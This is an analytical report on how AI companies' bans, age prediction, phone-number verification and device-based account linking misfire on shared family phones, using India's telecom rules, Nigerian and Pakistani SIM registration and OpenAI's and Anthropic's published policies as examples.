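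The researchers had separate ratings from both members of 272 two-person households. They merged each household's ratings into one artificial shared account and mixed these accounts with the 544 individual ones. Given a randomly chosen shared account and a randomly chosen single-user account, the software would rank the shared one as more likely to be shared 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure rose to 98% when the researchers created 300 artificial households by pairing random Netflix users.

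The 98% figure overstates how well the method works for people who live together. It comes from random strangers, who differ more from one another, and the team drew them from accounts that its software had already classed as having one user. The method did worst on households with similar tastes, so it may also do badly with relatives who ask about the same school, village and illnesses.

Even the 77% leaves many mistakes. The software could flag about 70% of the shared accounts, but 40% of the accounts it flagged had only one user. A third of the accounts in the real-household test were shared, and where sharing is rarer, a higher proportion of flagged accounts would have only one user. In the flagged accounts, the software assigned a little over 60% of films to the right person, compared with about half by guessing in a two-person household.

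The true number of shared accounts was unknown, and the estimate also depended heavily on how strict the criterion was. Of 54,390 Netflix accounts with more than 500 ratings each, researchers labelled about 17,600 as shared under one standard criterion and 4,072 under a stricter one.

An AI company has much more data than star ratings, and today's language models are much better at analyzing text than anything available in 2012. Its software would probably do better than these figures, but we don't know by how much. A result like the one for films would justify pausing before an automatic ban, but it would be far too unreliable for deciding which member of a family had written a threat.

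### Style, rhythm and short messages

Writing style looks more promising at first. *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion* (Verma, 2022) summarises joint research on people who return to Wikipedia under a new name after a ban. Software that analysed vocabulary and other habits that are hard to disguise could detect them from as few as three edits, and could match a suspected account with the banned one almost perfectly.

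But that is easier than separating the users of one account. Wikipedia's software compares two accounts, each assumed to have a single author. On a shared login, it would first have to find where one author stops and the next begins. The ban evaders were also easier to match because they returned to similar pages and often chose similar usernames. Those who lasted longest wrote differently, swearing less and sounding more objective, so even in this setting a determined offender can adapt.

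Typing rhythm could also, in principle, reveal that a phone has changed hands mid-conversation. An app can measure how long someone holds each key and how quickly they move to the next, and neither depends on the subject being discussed. But phone users also accept suggested words, paste text and dictate, each of which destroys the rhythm. If a daughter types for her mother, the rhythm would identify the daughter even though the request is her mother's.

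Short messages weaken all of these methods because they provide little evidence. In the film study, the penalty for adding a second person is much larger when there is little evidence, so the fit has to improve about 12 times as much with 20 ratings as with 500. Someone who borrows a phone to ask three questions a month is unlikely to write enough for software to recognise them, but three questions may be enough to get the account banned.

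Mixed languages probably cause software to overcount the users of some accounts and undercount those of others. Many people in India move between Hindi and English, sometimes in one sentence, and write Hindi in either Devanagari or Latin letters. Software might mistake one person who writes in two languages for two people. It might also mistake two relatives for one person if both write brief questions in romanised Hindi, because such short messages leave little room for differences in style. Neither the film ratings nor the Wikipedia edits can show how often these errors would happen.

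Identifying who is using an account also reduces privacy, because the company has to build a profile of each person, including people who never signed up or agreed to its terms. Zhang and colleagues noted in their film study that the same technique could reveal a household's make-up to advertisers, and that sharing an account may give people some unintended protection against this. The privacy risk is greater with a chatbot than with films. Some of the South Asian women in the phone-privacy research delete what they type so that relatives won't see it. If a company tells the account holder that a second user wrote a particular message, he may easily work out that it was his wife.

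Estimating only whether an account has several users would be less intrusive than working out who wrote each message, but less useful because it couldn't identify the offender. A reviewer could still use the estimate to avoid reading the history as one person's.

### One estimated age per account

Sharing is a more basic problem for age estimation than for risk scoring, because an account that a 45-year-old man shares with his 15-year-old daughter has no correct age. A risk score for a family is misleading, but it still measures something about the account.

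OpenAI introduced age prediction in January 2026. According to *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long an account has existed, when the user is active, how usage changes over time, and the age the user gave. A more recent help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, adds the general topics people discuss. If OpenAI isn't confident about a user's age, it defaults to the safer setting.

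That setting became a separate version of the chatbot in August. Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens* that people who say they are 13 to 17 get it automatically, as does anyone OpenAI predicts is under 18. This version restricts graphic violence, romantic or violent role play and content that promotes extreme dieting, among other things. ChatGPT also must not use romantic language or imply that it has feelings.

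The account normally stays open, so this is a much milder penalty than a ban. An adult who has lost some features can get them back by sending a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside verification company. In Italy, however, OpenAI deactivates accounts whose users miss a deadline for verifying their age.

OpenAI has not published how often it puts adults in the teen version by mistake. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes complaints from adults, but these don't show how common the error is. The most widely circulated figure is for the opposite error. Keegan, in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the system classed minors as adults about 12% of the time. The Decoder put the number of under-age users at about 100 million a week, which would mean some 12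 million misclassified minors.

The two errors trade off, so a low rate of one can accompany a high rate of the other. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users by September 2026. If around 900 million of them are adults, each percentage point of error would put nine million adults in the teen version. All of these figures are based on the assumption that each account has one user, whose age is estimated either correctly or incorrectly.

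On a shared account, the predicted age probably depends on who uses it most. If a father and daughter share one, that might be the father during the summer and the daughter in the weeks before an exam, when she spends long sessions after school asking about covalent bonds. OpenAI says its predictions can change over time, so the account could move into the teen version even though the same two people still use it.

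A system that reads the conversation might do better, because it could look for signs of who is typing at that moment. *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at a university in Beijing. It looks for clues such as school timetables or work shifts, and has to link each clue to the speaker so that it doesn't count a mother asking about her son's homework, or a man remembering his own school days, as a child.

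On 1,665 test dialogues, about half of them with minors, the system found 90% of the minors, and 94% of the people it labelled as minors were minors. The 94% figure would drop in ordinary use. If one user in ten were under 18, about 38% of the people flagged would be adults at the same error rates. The dialogues were also synthetic and entirely in Chinese.

People aren't reliable at this either. Fifty adults who read 40 of the harder dialogues were right 73% of the time, and 55% on the borderline ones. The researchers advise against taking any serious automated action based on the result alone.

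Their system also assumes one speaker per dialogue. If a father mentions his job and then hands the phone to his daughter, the system would probably class her as an adult, because it treats a job as a strong sign that the speaker is an adult and gives strong signs priority over weak ones.

Estimating age from voice isn't yet an easy solution. In *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026) tested three AI models on recordings of children under 13. The models judged the children to be over 13 in 2.5% to 42.5% of responses, and every model sometimes placed the same recording both under 13 and over 18.

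### When a child uses a parent's login

If the daughter in Bihar uses ChatGPT through her father's account, ChatGPT will most likely keep treating her as an adult. The account is old, its stated age is an adult's, and most of its activity may be an adult's too. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which Common Sense Media's research arm updated in October 2026, found a similar result on accounts with a single tester. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days of testing, even when testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

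This seems to conflict with the complaints from adults who were stuck in the teen version. Both could be true if the system gives more weight to weeks of behaviour than to a direct statement, and the testers may not have waited long enough. Either way, a child who occasionally borrows her father's login can't count on the system to protect her.

If her use does eventually switch the account to the teen version, her father will get an email and a prompt to verify his age. He has good reason to verify, because he is an adult and has lost features. But OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once its user has verified, so his daughter then gets the adult version whenever she uses his login, even though the system had correctly detected her. OpenAI presumably adopted this rule to spare adults repeated checks, and it makes sense for an account with one user.

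A linked account for the daughter would avoid this only if nobody else uses it. The Youth AI Safety Institute received no parental alerts when its testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new linked accounts. Alerts came only from accounts with weeks of history on sensitive topics. If alerts do depend on accumulated history, they could be unreliable on a teen account that two sisters share. One sister's weeks of research for a school project on depression might trigger an alert about the other, and a girl who uses the account only when she is desperate might never trigger one.

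Claude is for adults only, so a child's use of an adult's account puts it at risk. When a user says in a conversation that they are under 18, Anthropic's classifiers flag the statement for review, and Anthropic disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. It also said it was developing a classifier for subtler signs that a user is underage. On its page about identity checks, Anthropic lists "Under-18 usage" as a reason for a ban. That describes the daughter's homework questions, even though on a strict reading the account should survive because it belongs to her father.

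Enforcement may be less strict than the rules. In early 2026, Common Sense Media found that Claude kept talking to testers despite substantial evidence that they were teenagers. This finding covers Claude's behaviour during the conversation, and Anthropic can review an account afterwards.

Some age checks happen before a user types anything. Anthropic's *Minimum age requirement access restriction* explains that in certain US states, the Claude app relies on the age supplied by the phone's app store. On a family phone, that age comes from whichever relative's app-store account is on it, so a child would get through on an adult's account and parents would be locked out if the account were their child's. The arrangement doesn't apply in India, where it would work poorly because so many children borrow a phone.

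If Anthropic closes the father's account because his daughter mentioned her age, his obvious defence is to prove that he is over 18. That would show who owns the account, but not whether a child had used it.

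## Phone numbers that are borrowed, reassigned or registered to someone else

When an app sends a code to a phone number, a correct reply shows only that whoever typed it could read the message. A phone number looks like stronger evidence of identity than an email address because the mobile operator has usually checked somebody's ID before activating the SIM card, but that check covers only the person who bought the SIM.

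Suppose the daughter in Bihar borrows her father's number to open her own ChatGPT account. The mobile operator has the number registered to her father, OpenAI has whatever name she entered, and the verification code goes to a phone that four people use. If the family later gives up the line, the operator can reassign the number to a stranger while it is still linked to the daughter's account.

### OpenAI's rules for phone numbers

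According to OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?*, the company no longer requires phone verification to open an account or use ChatGPT. Developers must verify a number when they create their first API key, a code that connects their software to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI lets people in 13 countries sign up with a phone number and no email address. *Phone only signups* lists India, Pakistan and Algeria among them, but not Bangladesh or Nigeria, and OpenAI says it plans to add no others. The option is most useful to people without an email address, who are probably also more likely than average to share a phone. Their number is their login, so they depend on it more than other users do. They have to add an email address before they can buy a subscription or turn on multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login.

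OpenAI's *How many times can I use the same phone number* allows a number to complete phone verification at most three times, without exceptions. But under the rules for phone-only sign-up, a single use for developer verification prevents anyone from creating another account with that number. If a cousin who writes software once verified his developer account with the family's number, his relatives could no longer sign up with it, although he did nothing wrong.

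OpenAI's examples are not entirely consistent. In one, a user has verified two accounts with the same number and deletes one. OpenAI says the number will work again after 30 days, even though the other account should keep it locked.

OpenAI normally removes a phone number from its system 30 days after the user deletes their account. If OpenAI disabled the account for breaking its rules, the number stays locked, with no stated end date. OpenAI doesn't explain this exception, but it is probably meant to stop banned users from returning a month later with the same number.

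The lock does little to stop a determined offender, who can sign up with an email address or buy another SIM. It also affects everyone else who relies on the number. If the son in Bihar had opened his own account with the family's only number and OpenAI had banned that account, his mother could not use the number to open her own. She could still sign up by email, but phone sign-up is the option OpenAI offers to people who don't have an email address.

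Borrowing a number also causes trouble when someone forgets a password. OpenAI sends the reset code by text message, and the user must enter it on a device that has logged in to the account before. If a woman signed up on her own handset with a neighbour's number, the neighbour would receive the code but could not use it to take over the account from his own phone. This protects her account, but if she lost her handset, his help would not be enough to get her back in. On a shared phone, the device check does not protect a user from relatives, because they already have a device that has logged in.

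### When a number changes hands

OpenAI acknowledges that a previous subscriber's sign-ups sometimes count against a phone number's current user. In one of its examples, a user remembers opening two accounts but gets the error "Too many signups with this number." OpenAI says that recycled or reused numbers can cause this and that "Currently, there is no workaround." It suggests contacting support or waiting for an update "targeted for 2025", wording that was unchanged in July 2026. It also suggests trying a different number, which doesn't help much if the user had to borrow this one.

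OpenAI doesn't publish how often this happens. The best-known measurements of recycled numbers come from the United States. *Security and Privacy Risks of Number Recycling at Mobile Carriers in the United States* (2021), by Kevin Lee and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University, reports on a sample of 259 numbers that two large operators were offering to new customers. Of these, 171, or about two-thirds, were still tied to existing accounts on popular websites. In a separate test, Lee and Narayanan held 200 recycled numbers for a week, and 19 received calls or messages that were sensitive for the previous subscriber's security or privacy.

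The study was mainly about the risk that a new subscriber might hijack the old subscriber's accounts. It also predates ChatGPT, and operators elsewhere may reassign numbers faster or slower. But a number still tied to an old account can also cause trouble for its new subscriber, so the two-thirds figure suggests this kind of error could be common wherever a company limits sign-ups by number.

A longer wait before reassignment would not solve the problem. India's telecom regulator told the country's Supreme Court in 2023 that operators there leave a number unused for at least 90 days. OpenAI releases a number 30 days after its user deletes their account, but someone who has lost a SIM or stopped paying for it has little reason to delete the account.

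Numbers that fraudsters have used are a particular risk because operators are more likely to cut them off and OpenAI is more likely to have banned an account that used them. If an operator later reassigns such a number, the new subscriber may inherit a lock with no end date.

*Union Minister Shri Jyotiraditya Scindia highlights measures undertaken through Digital Intelligence Platform* (2026), a statement by India's Ministry of Communications, describes a Mobile Number Revocation List, which records which numbers operators have disconnected, when and why. An AI company with access to the list could see that a banned account's number was disconnected after the ban, and let whoever has the number now sign up with it. The government shares the list through a platform used by more than 1,200 organisations, including police forces, banks, payment companies and telecom operators. The ministry doesn't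 mention AI companies among them.

### Who has to follow India's new rules

India has gone further than most countries in treating phone numbers as proof of identity. Press coverage often conflates its measures, which apply to different companies and started at different times.

| Measure | Who must comply | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Name matching | Telecom operators, and any business the government directs to check its users' numbers | Rules in force since 22 October 2025 |
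| Orders to block a number | Telecom operators and any business that identifies users by number | Extended beyond operators on 22 October 2025 |
| SIM binding | Messaging and social apps that the government named | Issued on 28 November 2025, with compliance due by 31 December 2026 |
| Photo checks for people with too many SIMs | Telecom operators | Began in August 2026 |

The rules on name matching and blocking are amendments to India's 2024 telecom cyber security rules. They created a category called the telecommunication identifier user entity, which SCC Online's *Telecommunications (Telecom Cyber Security) Amendment Rules, 2025* describes as anyone other than a telecom operator who uses identifiers such as phone numbers to recognise customers or deliver a service. OpenAI probably belongs to this category because it lets Indians log in with only a phone number. The category probably excludes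 companies that identify their users only by email.

### Matching names to numbers

The government is setting up a Mobile Number Validation platform for name matching. A business submits the number a customer gave, and the platform passes the request to the operator, which checks whether the customer matches the subscriber in its records. The business pays a fee for this. The government can order a business to use the platform, and other businesses can use it with the government's permission.

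The aim is to catch mule accounts, which people open or lend out for a fraudster to use. The Ministry of Communications' *Department of Telecommunications' Amendment to Telecommunication Cyber Security (TCS) Rules, 2025* (2025) describes the test as whether a number "genuinely belongs to the person whose credentials are on record". It is reasonable for a bank to check this, since a loan in one person's name linked to another person's phone number is a common sign of fraud.

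Many honest families also have an account in one name and a SIM in another. A daughter who registers in her own name with her father's number therefore fails a test that compares the two names, just as a mule does. In *The Cost of Telecom Cyber Security*, a paper for CUTS, Jugiani (2025) argues that women, children and older people could lose access to school apps, health portals, welfare schemes and bank accounts in this way. Jugiani proposes relaxing the test for services that mainly teach young people, or letting schools vouch for their students.

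This forecast may be too pessimistic, because a business could respond to a mismatch by asking another question instead of refusing service. When the law firm AZB & Partners reviewed the amendments in November 2025, the government had not yet fully specified the platform's fees or technical design, so it was too early to observe how businesses would respond.

The daughter could avoid a mismatch by registering in her father's name. She would pass the check, and the company would have confirmed the wrong person's identity. If she or anyone else later misused the account, the evidence against her father would look stronger than it does today. Strict name matching could therefore reduce visible mismatches without making the records more accurate.

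### Blocking a number everywhere

The government could already order telecom operators to suspend a number. Since the 2025 amendments, it can also order businesses that identify users by number to stop accepting that number. AZB & Partners' *Telecommunications (Telecom Cyber Security) Amendment Rules, 2025 Notified* (2025) warns that a person could lose communications, payments and other services at the same time.

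According to the Department of Telecommunications' *Telecom Cyber Security*, the government ordinarily sends a notice and gives the recipient seven days to reply before it issues an order. If it considers immediate action necessary in the public interest, it can suspend the number without notice, as long as it records its reasons. The person affected then has 30 days to object in writing. AZB & Partners found little detail on what evidence counts or how quickly a mistakenly suspended number must be restored.

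The government sends the notice to the person the operator issued the number to. If a man has moved to Mumbai for work and left his wife a SIM in his name, the notice goes to him. She might learn of the order only when her apps stop working. Even if she knew in time, the records would give her no obvious standing to reply, although she may be the only person who can explain how the number was used.

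Speed matters in some of these cases, because a fraudster who gets seven days' warning can move the money and throw away the SIM. But the argument for acting quickly is weaker for an AI company than for a bank, because leaving a chatbot account open for another day rarely lets someone empty a victim's savings. The company can also usually stop one harmful conversation without closing the account.

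### What SIM binding would and wouldn't stop

Messaging apps normally check a number only once, at registration, so an account keeps working even if its user removes the SIM or the operator deactivates it. *DOT's directions for SIM binding for prevention of misuse of telecommunication identifiers* (2025), another statement by the Ministry of Communications, argues that criminals abroad exploit this to run scams from Indian numbers, including "digital arrest", in which callers pose as police or officials and persuade victims that they are under arrest. The ministry put India's 2024 losses from cyber fraud at over 228 billion rupees (roughly $2.7 billion). With SIM binding, the app would work only while the registered SIM was active and in the phone.

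Accounts differ on whether SIM binding is in force because the directions are legally in place, but the government has moved the deadline and apps don't yet have to comply. The Department of Telecommunications originally gave companies 90 days to comply and 120 to report back. *SIM Binding Compliance Deadline* (Rediff, 2026) reports that a minister told parliament in April 2026 that companies had until 31 December. *Govt to enforce SIM binding for WhatsApp, Telegram from Jan 1* (Kumar, 2026) reports that a department official confirmed in October that the measure would take effect on 1 January 2027.

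The deadline could conceivably slip again, though the government shows no sign of wanting that. WhatsApp, which has more than 500 million users in India, privately resisted the rule and was given until the end of the year to comply, according to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rules, Gets December 31 Ultimatum* (2026). The government refused WhatsApp's offer to apply the rule only to high-risk users, Kanchwala (2026) wrote in *WhatsApp Resists India's SIM-Binding Rule, Faces December 31 Deadline From Government*. In February, ThePrint quoted the communications minister, Jyotiraditya Scindia, as saying of such disputes, "On national security issues, there can be no compromise."

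There is similar confusion about who has to comply. The ministry addressed the directions only to WhatsApp, Telegram, Snapchat, Arattai, ShareChat, Josh, JioChat and Signal, and Kumar reports that Snapchat has since received an exemption. Gupta and Gupta, in *India's SIM-binding mandate*, describe the directions as applying to telecommunication identifier user entities, which could suggest that every business in that broad category must bind its app to a SIM. ChatGPT isn't on the ministry's list. The government could probably extend the requirement to OpenAI, because the legal category is wide enough, but that would take a separate direction.

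The government did relax one of its original requirements, that web versions of the apps log users out at least every six hours. *DoT extends deadline for OTT app SIM binding to December 31, 2026*, an article in the Indian trade press, reported that the department had replaced this with immediate logout in cases of suspected fraud. Kumar still listed the six-hour rule in October, but the minister had told parliament in April that the government specified no interval, and the parliamentary reply is the better authority.

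SIM binding, which checks that a particular SIM is in a particular phone, would disrupt some kinds of sharing but not others. A woman who registered WhatsApp on her own phone with her neighbour's number would lose access, because the SIM is in his phone. A student whose account depends on a SIM in his mother's phone in another city would lose access too. A family that shares one phone with the SIM inside could carry on as before, because binding doesn't identify who is using the phone.

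If OpenAI had bound ChatGPT to the family's SIM in the Bihar example, the son could still have written the same fraudulent messages on the same phone. The rule might have made it slightly harder for him to return on a friend's phone, but only if signing up required a phone number, which it generally doesn't.

The government's argument is much stronger for cross-border scams than for misuse within a household. A caller in another country can't easily keep an Indian SIM active in every phone he uses. But Jugiani points out that criminals can still get SIMs with false papers or through people who lend their identities. Binding an account to one of those SIMs would link it to someone other than the fraudster.

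### What families expected

In its survey on phone sharing, CUTS also asked people how they would cope with SIM binding. Those who shared phones and SIMs expected less inconvenience than others did. In Jugiani's statistical model, which allowed for factors such as age and income, sharing had a coefficient of −1.14, which means that the odds of reporting a higher level of inconvenience were about a third as high for people who shared as for those who didn't.

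Jugiani suggests that this is because the survey questioned the wrong people. It questioned the main SIM holders, who receive the codes and can type them in, but not the relatives who have to wait for a code. That is plausible, especially since many SIM holders said they were far away when relatives used their accounts. But the explanation is also convenient for an organisation that opposes the rule, and the survey can't test it. Perhaps families that share are used to passing codes around and would cope fairly well.

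Another answer supports the more worrying reading. CUTS asked what would happen if relatives could not use messaging apps without a SIM of their own, and the most common response was that they would need to get a new one. For a family that can afford the extra SIM, this might be a mild nuisance, and it could even make enforcement fairer because each person would have a separate number. But if the father buys all the SIMs with his own papers, the operator's records will list every line under his name.

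The survey measured expectations, since SIM binding had not begun. When CUTS published it in February 2026, the plan still included the six-hour logout, and several questions concerned that rule. Half of the respondents said they would probably face all four difficulties in CUTS's index, including having to log in to web versions repeatedly. The change in April removed much of the reason for that complaint, so the index probably overstates the trouble people will have with the current plan.

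### Too many SIMs in one name

An Indian can have at most nine mobile connections, or six in Jammu and Kashmir, Assam and the north-east. Fraudsters have used large batches of SIMs, so a limit makes sense. It has been hard to enforce because a person can buy SIMs from several operators, none of which sees the others' records.

The Department of Telecommunications' *Instructions for reverification of existing mobile connections* (2026), a circular of 17 August, explains how the government intends to find people over the limit. Operators upload their subscriber records to a central platform, which groups the connections that appear to belong to one person. When someone reaches the limit, the platform gives every operator a representative photograph of them. From 24 August, operators had to use these photographs to recognise such people if they tried to get another SIM.

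At first, operators could make the comparison the day after a sale. If a new line exceeded the limit, they had to suspend it immediately until someone resolved the issue. They had until 30 November to build the check into the sale, so that they would refuse any SIM over the limit before activating it. The new check is less disruptive because nobody loses a number they have already started to use.

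Nine lines are enough for most families, but a man reaches that limit if he buys two SIMs for himself and one each for his wife, his parents, three children and a widowed sister. If he then buys a tenth for a nephew, the nephew's line is disconnected. Similarly, if subscribers already over the limit don't choose which lines to give up, the operator disconnects the ones they acquired most recently. This is easy to administer, but the order in which a family bought its SIMs doesn't indicate who has misused one.

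The circular describes the grouping as "best-effort" and gives no error rate. The same name may appear in the records under several spellings, and relatives can look alike. With hundreds of millions of subscribers, even a rare mistake would affect many people. But an operator can check a disputed match by looking at the person in its shop, which an AI company usually can't do.

### How many lines India has cut

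By February 2026, operators had disconnected more than 8.8 million lines that a government AI tool had marked as suspicious and that failed re-verification, according to the Ministry of Communications. They had also disconnected 3.95 million after people reported suspected fraud.

The first figure doesn't show how many of these lines fraudsters used. Some subscribers may have failed because they had given false papers, and others because they never responded. A woman using a SIM registered to her late father can't complete a check that requires him. The ministry doesn't say how many lines were restored, which would help show how often the tool cut off someone with a good explanation.

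The 3.95 million disconnections came from only 793,000 reports, or about five lines per report. Some reports might have named several numbers, but it seems likely that the authorities also cut other lines connected to the one reported. That would be an efficient way to stop a gang with many SIMs, but it would be harsh on a household in which one man has registered everybody's phone.

Apart from disconnections, the department also assigns suspicious numbers a Financial Fraud Risk Indicator of medium, high or very high, and banks can delay or refuse payments to them. In April 2026, the Press Information Bureau (2026) announced that the department would share these ratings and the revocation list with India's securities regulator. Because a rating applies to the number, suspicion about one user can affect everyone else who depends on it, across multiple services.

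The ministry credits the indicator with preventing over 14 billion rupees of potential fraud between its launch in May 2025 and February 2026. That would be a worthwhile saving, equal to about 6% of the losses reported for all of 2024. But financial institutions supplied the total, based on refused transactions and alerts to customers. It may include honest payments that banks refused and payments that customers would have cancelled without a warning. It also measures the effect of the risk ratings, so it is little evidence of what India gained by disconnecting 12.8 million lines, and no evidence of what SIM binding achieved.

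### Nigeria and Pakistan

Nigeria disconnected people on a larger scale by requiring every SIM to be linked to its owner's National Identification Number. After extending the deadline several times, the government ordered operators to bar outgoing calls from unlinked lines on 4 April 2022. It said subscribers had submitted identity numbers for over 125 million SIMs. About 198 million lines were active at the time, so the order affected roughly 73 million, more than a third.

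Subscribers could restore a line by linking it to an identity number, but many people had none and enrolment was slow. The Nigerian Communications Commission, the telecom regulator, moved in stages to full disconnection during 2024. After a wave of disconnections at the end of July, crowds went to operators' shops. The regulator told the companies to reconnect those lines, then set a final deadline of 14 September. By August, it reported that subscribers had linked over 153 million lines, or 96%, up from 69.7% in January.

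The rise to 96% shows that the threat of disconnection made people comply. It doesn't show how many of the 73 million barred lines were restored, because abandoned lines drop out of the total, or whether the names are right. For someone without an identity number, an obvious way to keep a line was to have it linked to a relative's. The statistics count such a line as successfully linked, even though it is registered in someone else's name.

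After the Taliban killed more than 130 schoolchildren in Peshawar in December 2014, Pakistan required mobile subscribers to confirm their SIMs with a fingerprint that matched the national identity database. The number of mobile subscriptions fell from about 140 million in June 2014 to 115 million a year later, according to the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority's annual counts, then recovered to 133 million by June 2016. These totals also reflect new, restored and abandoned lines, so operators probably cut off more than 25 million.

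A fingerprint is much harder to fake than a photocopied identity card, and the campaign must have removed many SIMs that nobody could account for. But the check only established who gave the fingerprint that day, not who used the SIM afterwards. A husband could satisfy the rule by giving his fingerprint for his wife's SIM, and her number would then be recorded as his.

Neither campaign measured its effect on fraud well. Pakistan's was mainly a response to terrorism, and so much else changed in both countries that comparing crime before and after would not isolate the effect of registration. In *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016), GSMA found no empirical evidence that compulsory registration directly reduces crime. GSMA represents the operators that pay for registration, however, and its review is ten years old. India's newer and more elaborate system might do better.

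Telecom regulators start with an identity document and a counter where a person can appear. An AI company that accepts a phone number relies on that check second-hand, often years later, and can't see whose name the number is registered under. Losing access to a chatbot is usually less serious than losing a phone line, which in Nigeria or Pakistan may also be someone's access to money, but the AI company is less able to find out that it has the wrong person.

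## Linking accounts by device and internet address

A company can connect a new account with one it has banned by comparing phone numbers, devices, internet addresses, email addresses and behaviour. Account linking means treating several accounts as one person's because they have such things in common. Without it, a ban would have little effect, since most people can open another account in a few minutes. But if four relatives use the same phone, the company can mistake them for one person with four accounts.

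### The second account in the Tumbler Ridge case

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia, and then herself. Police said about 25 people were injured, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's minister for AI that software had detected the account, staff had reviewed it, and OpenAI had shut it down for breaking its usage policy. OpenAI did not tell the police because the reviewers saw no credible and imminent planning, but O'Leary wrote that it would do so under its current criteria.

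After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. Its existing system for recognising banned users who return had missed her. OpenAI gave the second account to the police and promised to improve its detection, prioritising the highest-risk offenders.

O'Leary did not explain when the shooter opened the second account or what she used it for. *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (Canadian Press, in paNOW, 2026) describes her as getting past systems that stop banned users from creating accounts, which suggests that she opened it after the ban. The letter does not show whether finding the account earlier would have prevented anything, but the case shows that a company can identify a dangerous user, ban her and still leave her with access.

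It probably also made OpenAI worry more about missing a dangerous user's second account than about wrongly closing an innocent person's account. Ministers summon the company's executives if it overlooks a killer's second account, but hardly anyone will hear of it if the company closes a tailor's account in Bihar because her son committed fraud on the same phone. This gives OpenAI a strong incentive to link accounts on weaker evidence.

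OpenAI says it may close a banned user's other accounts. This is reasonable if the company knows which accounts those are, but it has not published how it identifies them or how often it is wrong.

Companies also link accounts to deal with organised abuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes large networks of fraudulent accounts that resell access to Claude. Some AI developers used these networks to collect Claude's answers as training data for their own models. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic traced these campaigns to particular developers partly by comparing internet addresses and the technical data attached to requests.

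Skeadas, Ferentinos and colleagues point out in *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* that one person with a script can create hundreds of accounts a second, while human review is expensive. No team of reviewers could keep up with that one account at a time, and Skeadas and colleagues accept that platforms may have to penalise such accounts in bulk. However, a search for many accounts on few devices will also find families and phone shops.

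### From one banned account to sixty-two

Account links form what mathematicians call a graph. Each account is a point, and a line joins two accounts if they have used the same device, number or address. To extend a ban, a company starts at the banned account and follows the lines.

Suppose the family in Bihar had followed OpenAI's advice and each opened an account. Account A is the son's, B the mother's, C the father's and D the daughter's, and all four are used on the family phone. The daughter has also signed in on a phone at a local print shop to print her revision notes. Another 59 customers have signed in on the shop's phone, each with one account. The company then bans A because the son has been writing fraudulent bank messages.

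| Steps from A | Other accounts reached in total | Accounts added at this step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | B, C and D, through the family phone |
| 2 | 62 | The 59 other customers, through the shop phone |
| 3 | 239 | 177 relatives of those customers |

The third row, unlike the first two, assumes that each customer shares a phone at home with three other accounts and that no households overlap. None of the 62 accounts belongs to the son, so every extra ban is a collateral penalty, and 59 of the people affected have never met him.

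Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic publishes how many steps it follows from one account to the next. Stopping after one seems the obvious choice for an ordinary ban, but companies sometimes have reason to go further. Meta's *Account Integrity* policy covers accounts with the same owner as a disabled one, as well as accounts that show "close linkage" with a network that breaks or evades the rules, even if they have different owners.

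The broader rule makes sense for a gang of scammers in which each member runs a few accounts, because closing one member's accounts would leave the others free to continue. However, Meta doesn't define "close". It lists situations in which it may ask for more information to establish who owns an account, such as when someone may have hacked it, but several people using one device isn't one of them.

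A few heavily shared devices can create most of the links between accounts. The family phone connects four accounts, which makes six pairs, while the shop phone connects 60 accounts, which makes 60 × 59 ÷ 2 = 1,770 pairs. If a company treated all pairs alike, more than 99% of the links in this example would come from the print shop, and nearly all of them would join strangers.

### Why limits help the shop but not the family

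A simple remedy is to ignore any device that too many accounts have used. With a limit of ten, the company removes the shop phone from the graph, and the ban on A reaches three other accounts no matter how many steps the company follows. The company will sometimes miss a banned person's new account because of the limit, but on a device with 60 accounts it had little chance of picking the right one anyway.

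A company could also give a link less weight as more accounts share the device. Suppose it assumes that a banned user has one other account on the same phone, but the company doesn't know which. Each of the other accounts on the family phone then gets a score of 1 in 3, and each of the others on the shop phone gets 1 in 59. Multiplying along the path from the son to a shop customer gives 1 in 177, or about 0.6%, which is below any sensible threshold, so the customers would be spared.

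Neither version helps the mother, because both give accounts higher scores when fewer of them share a phone. The groups most likely to be households therefore score highest. If the company counted only accounts and devices, it could not tell a family of four with an account each from one person who opened four accounts to commit fraud.

Another safeguard is to require several links before treating two accounts as one person's. Suppose the chance that two unrelated accounts share a device is one in a hundred, and likewise for a phone number and for an internet address. If these coincidences were independent, the accounts would share all three in only one case in a million. The shop's customers would again avoid being linked, because they have different phone numbers.

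Matches between relatives' accounts aren't independent. The relatives share a phone because they live together, and they share a number and internet address because they share the phone. Software that counts the three matches as separate pieces of evidence will rate it almost certain that the mother and son are one person, when the matches show only that they use the same phone. A recycled number can also falsely link the family to a stranger.

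The extra evidence therefore has to come from something that relatives don't normally share. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) gives an example. It is the first ruling on a permanent account ban by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions. The holder of an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted pictures of a journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta closed the account and others that it linked to the same user, two of which had also posted about the journalist.

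The content of those two accounts supported the link. The Board does not describe how Meta connected the accounts, or what was on any others it closed. The Board agreed that Meta was right to ban the main account. According to the journalist, the man had been harassing her through several accounts and stalking her offline, so banning only the main account would have done little to protect her.

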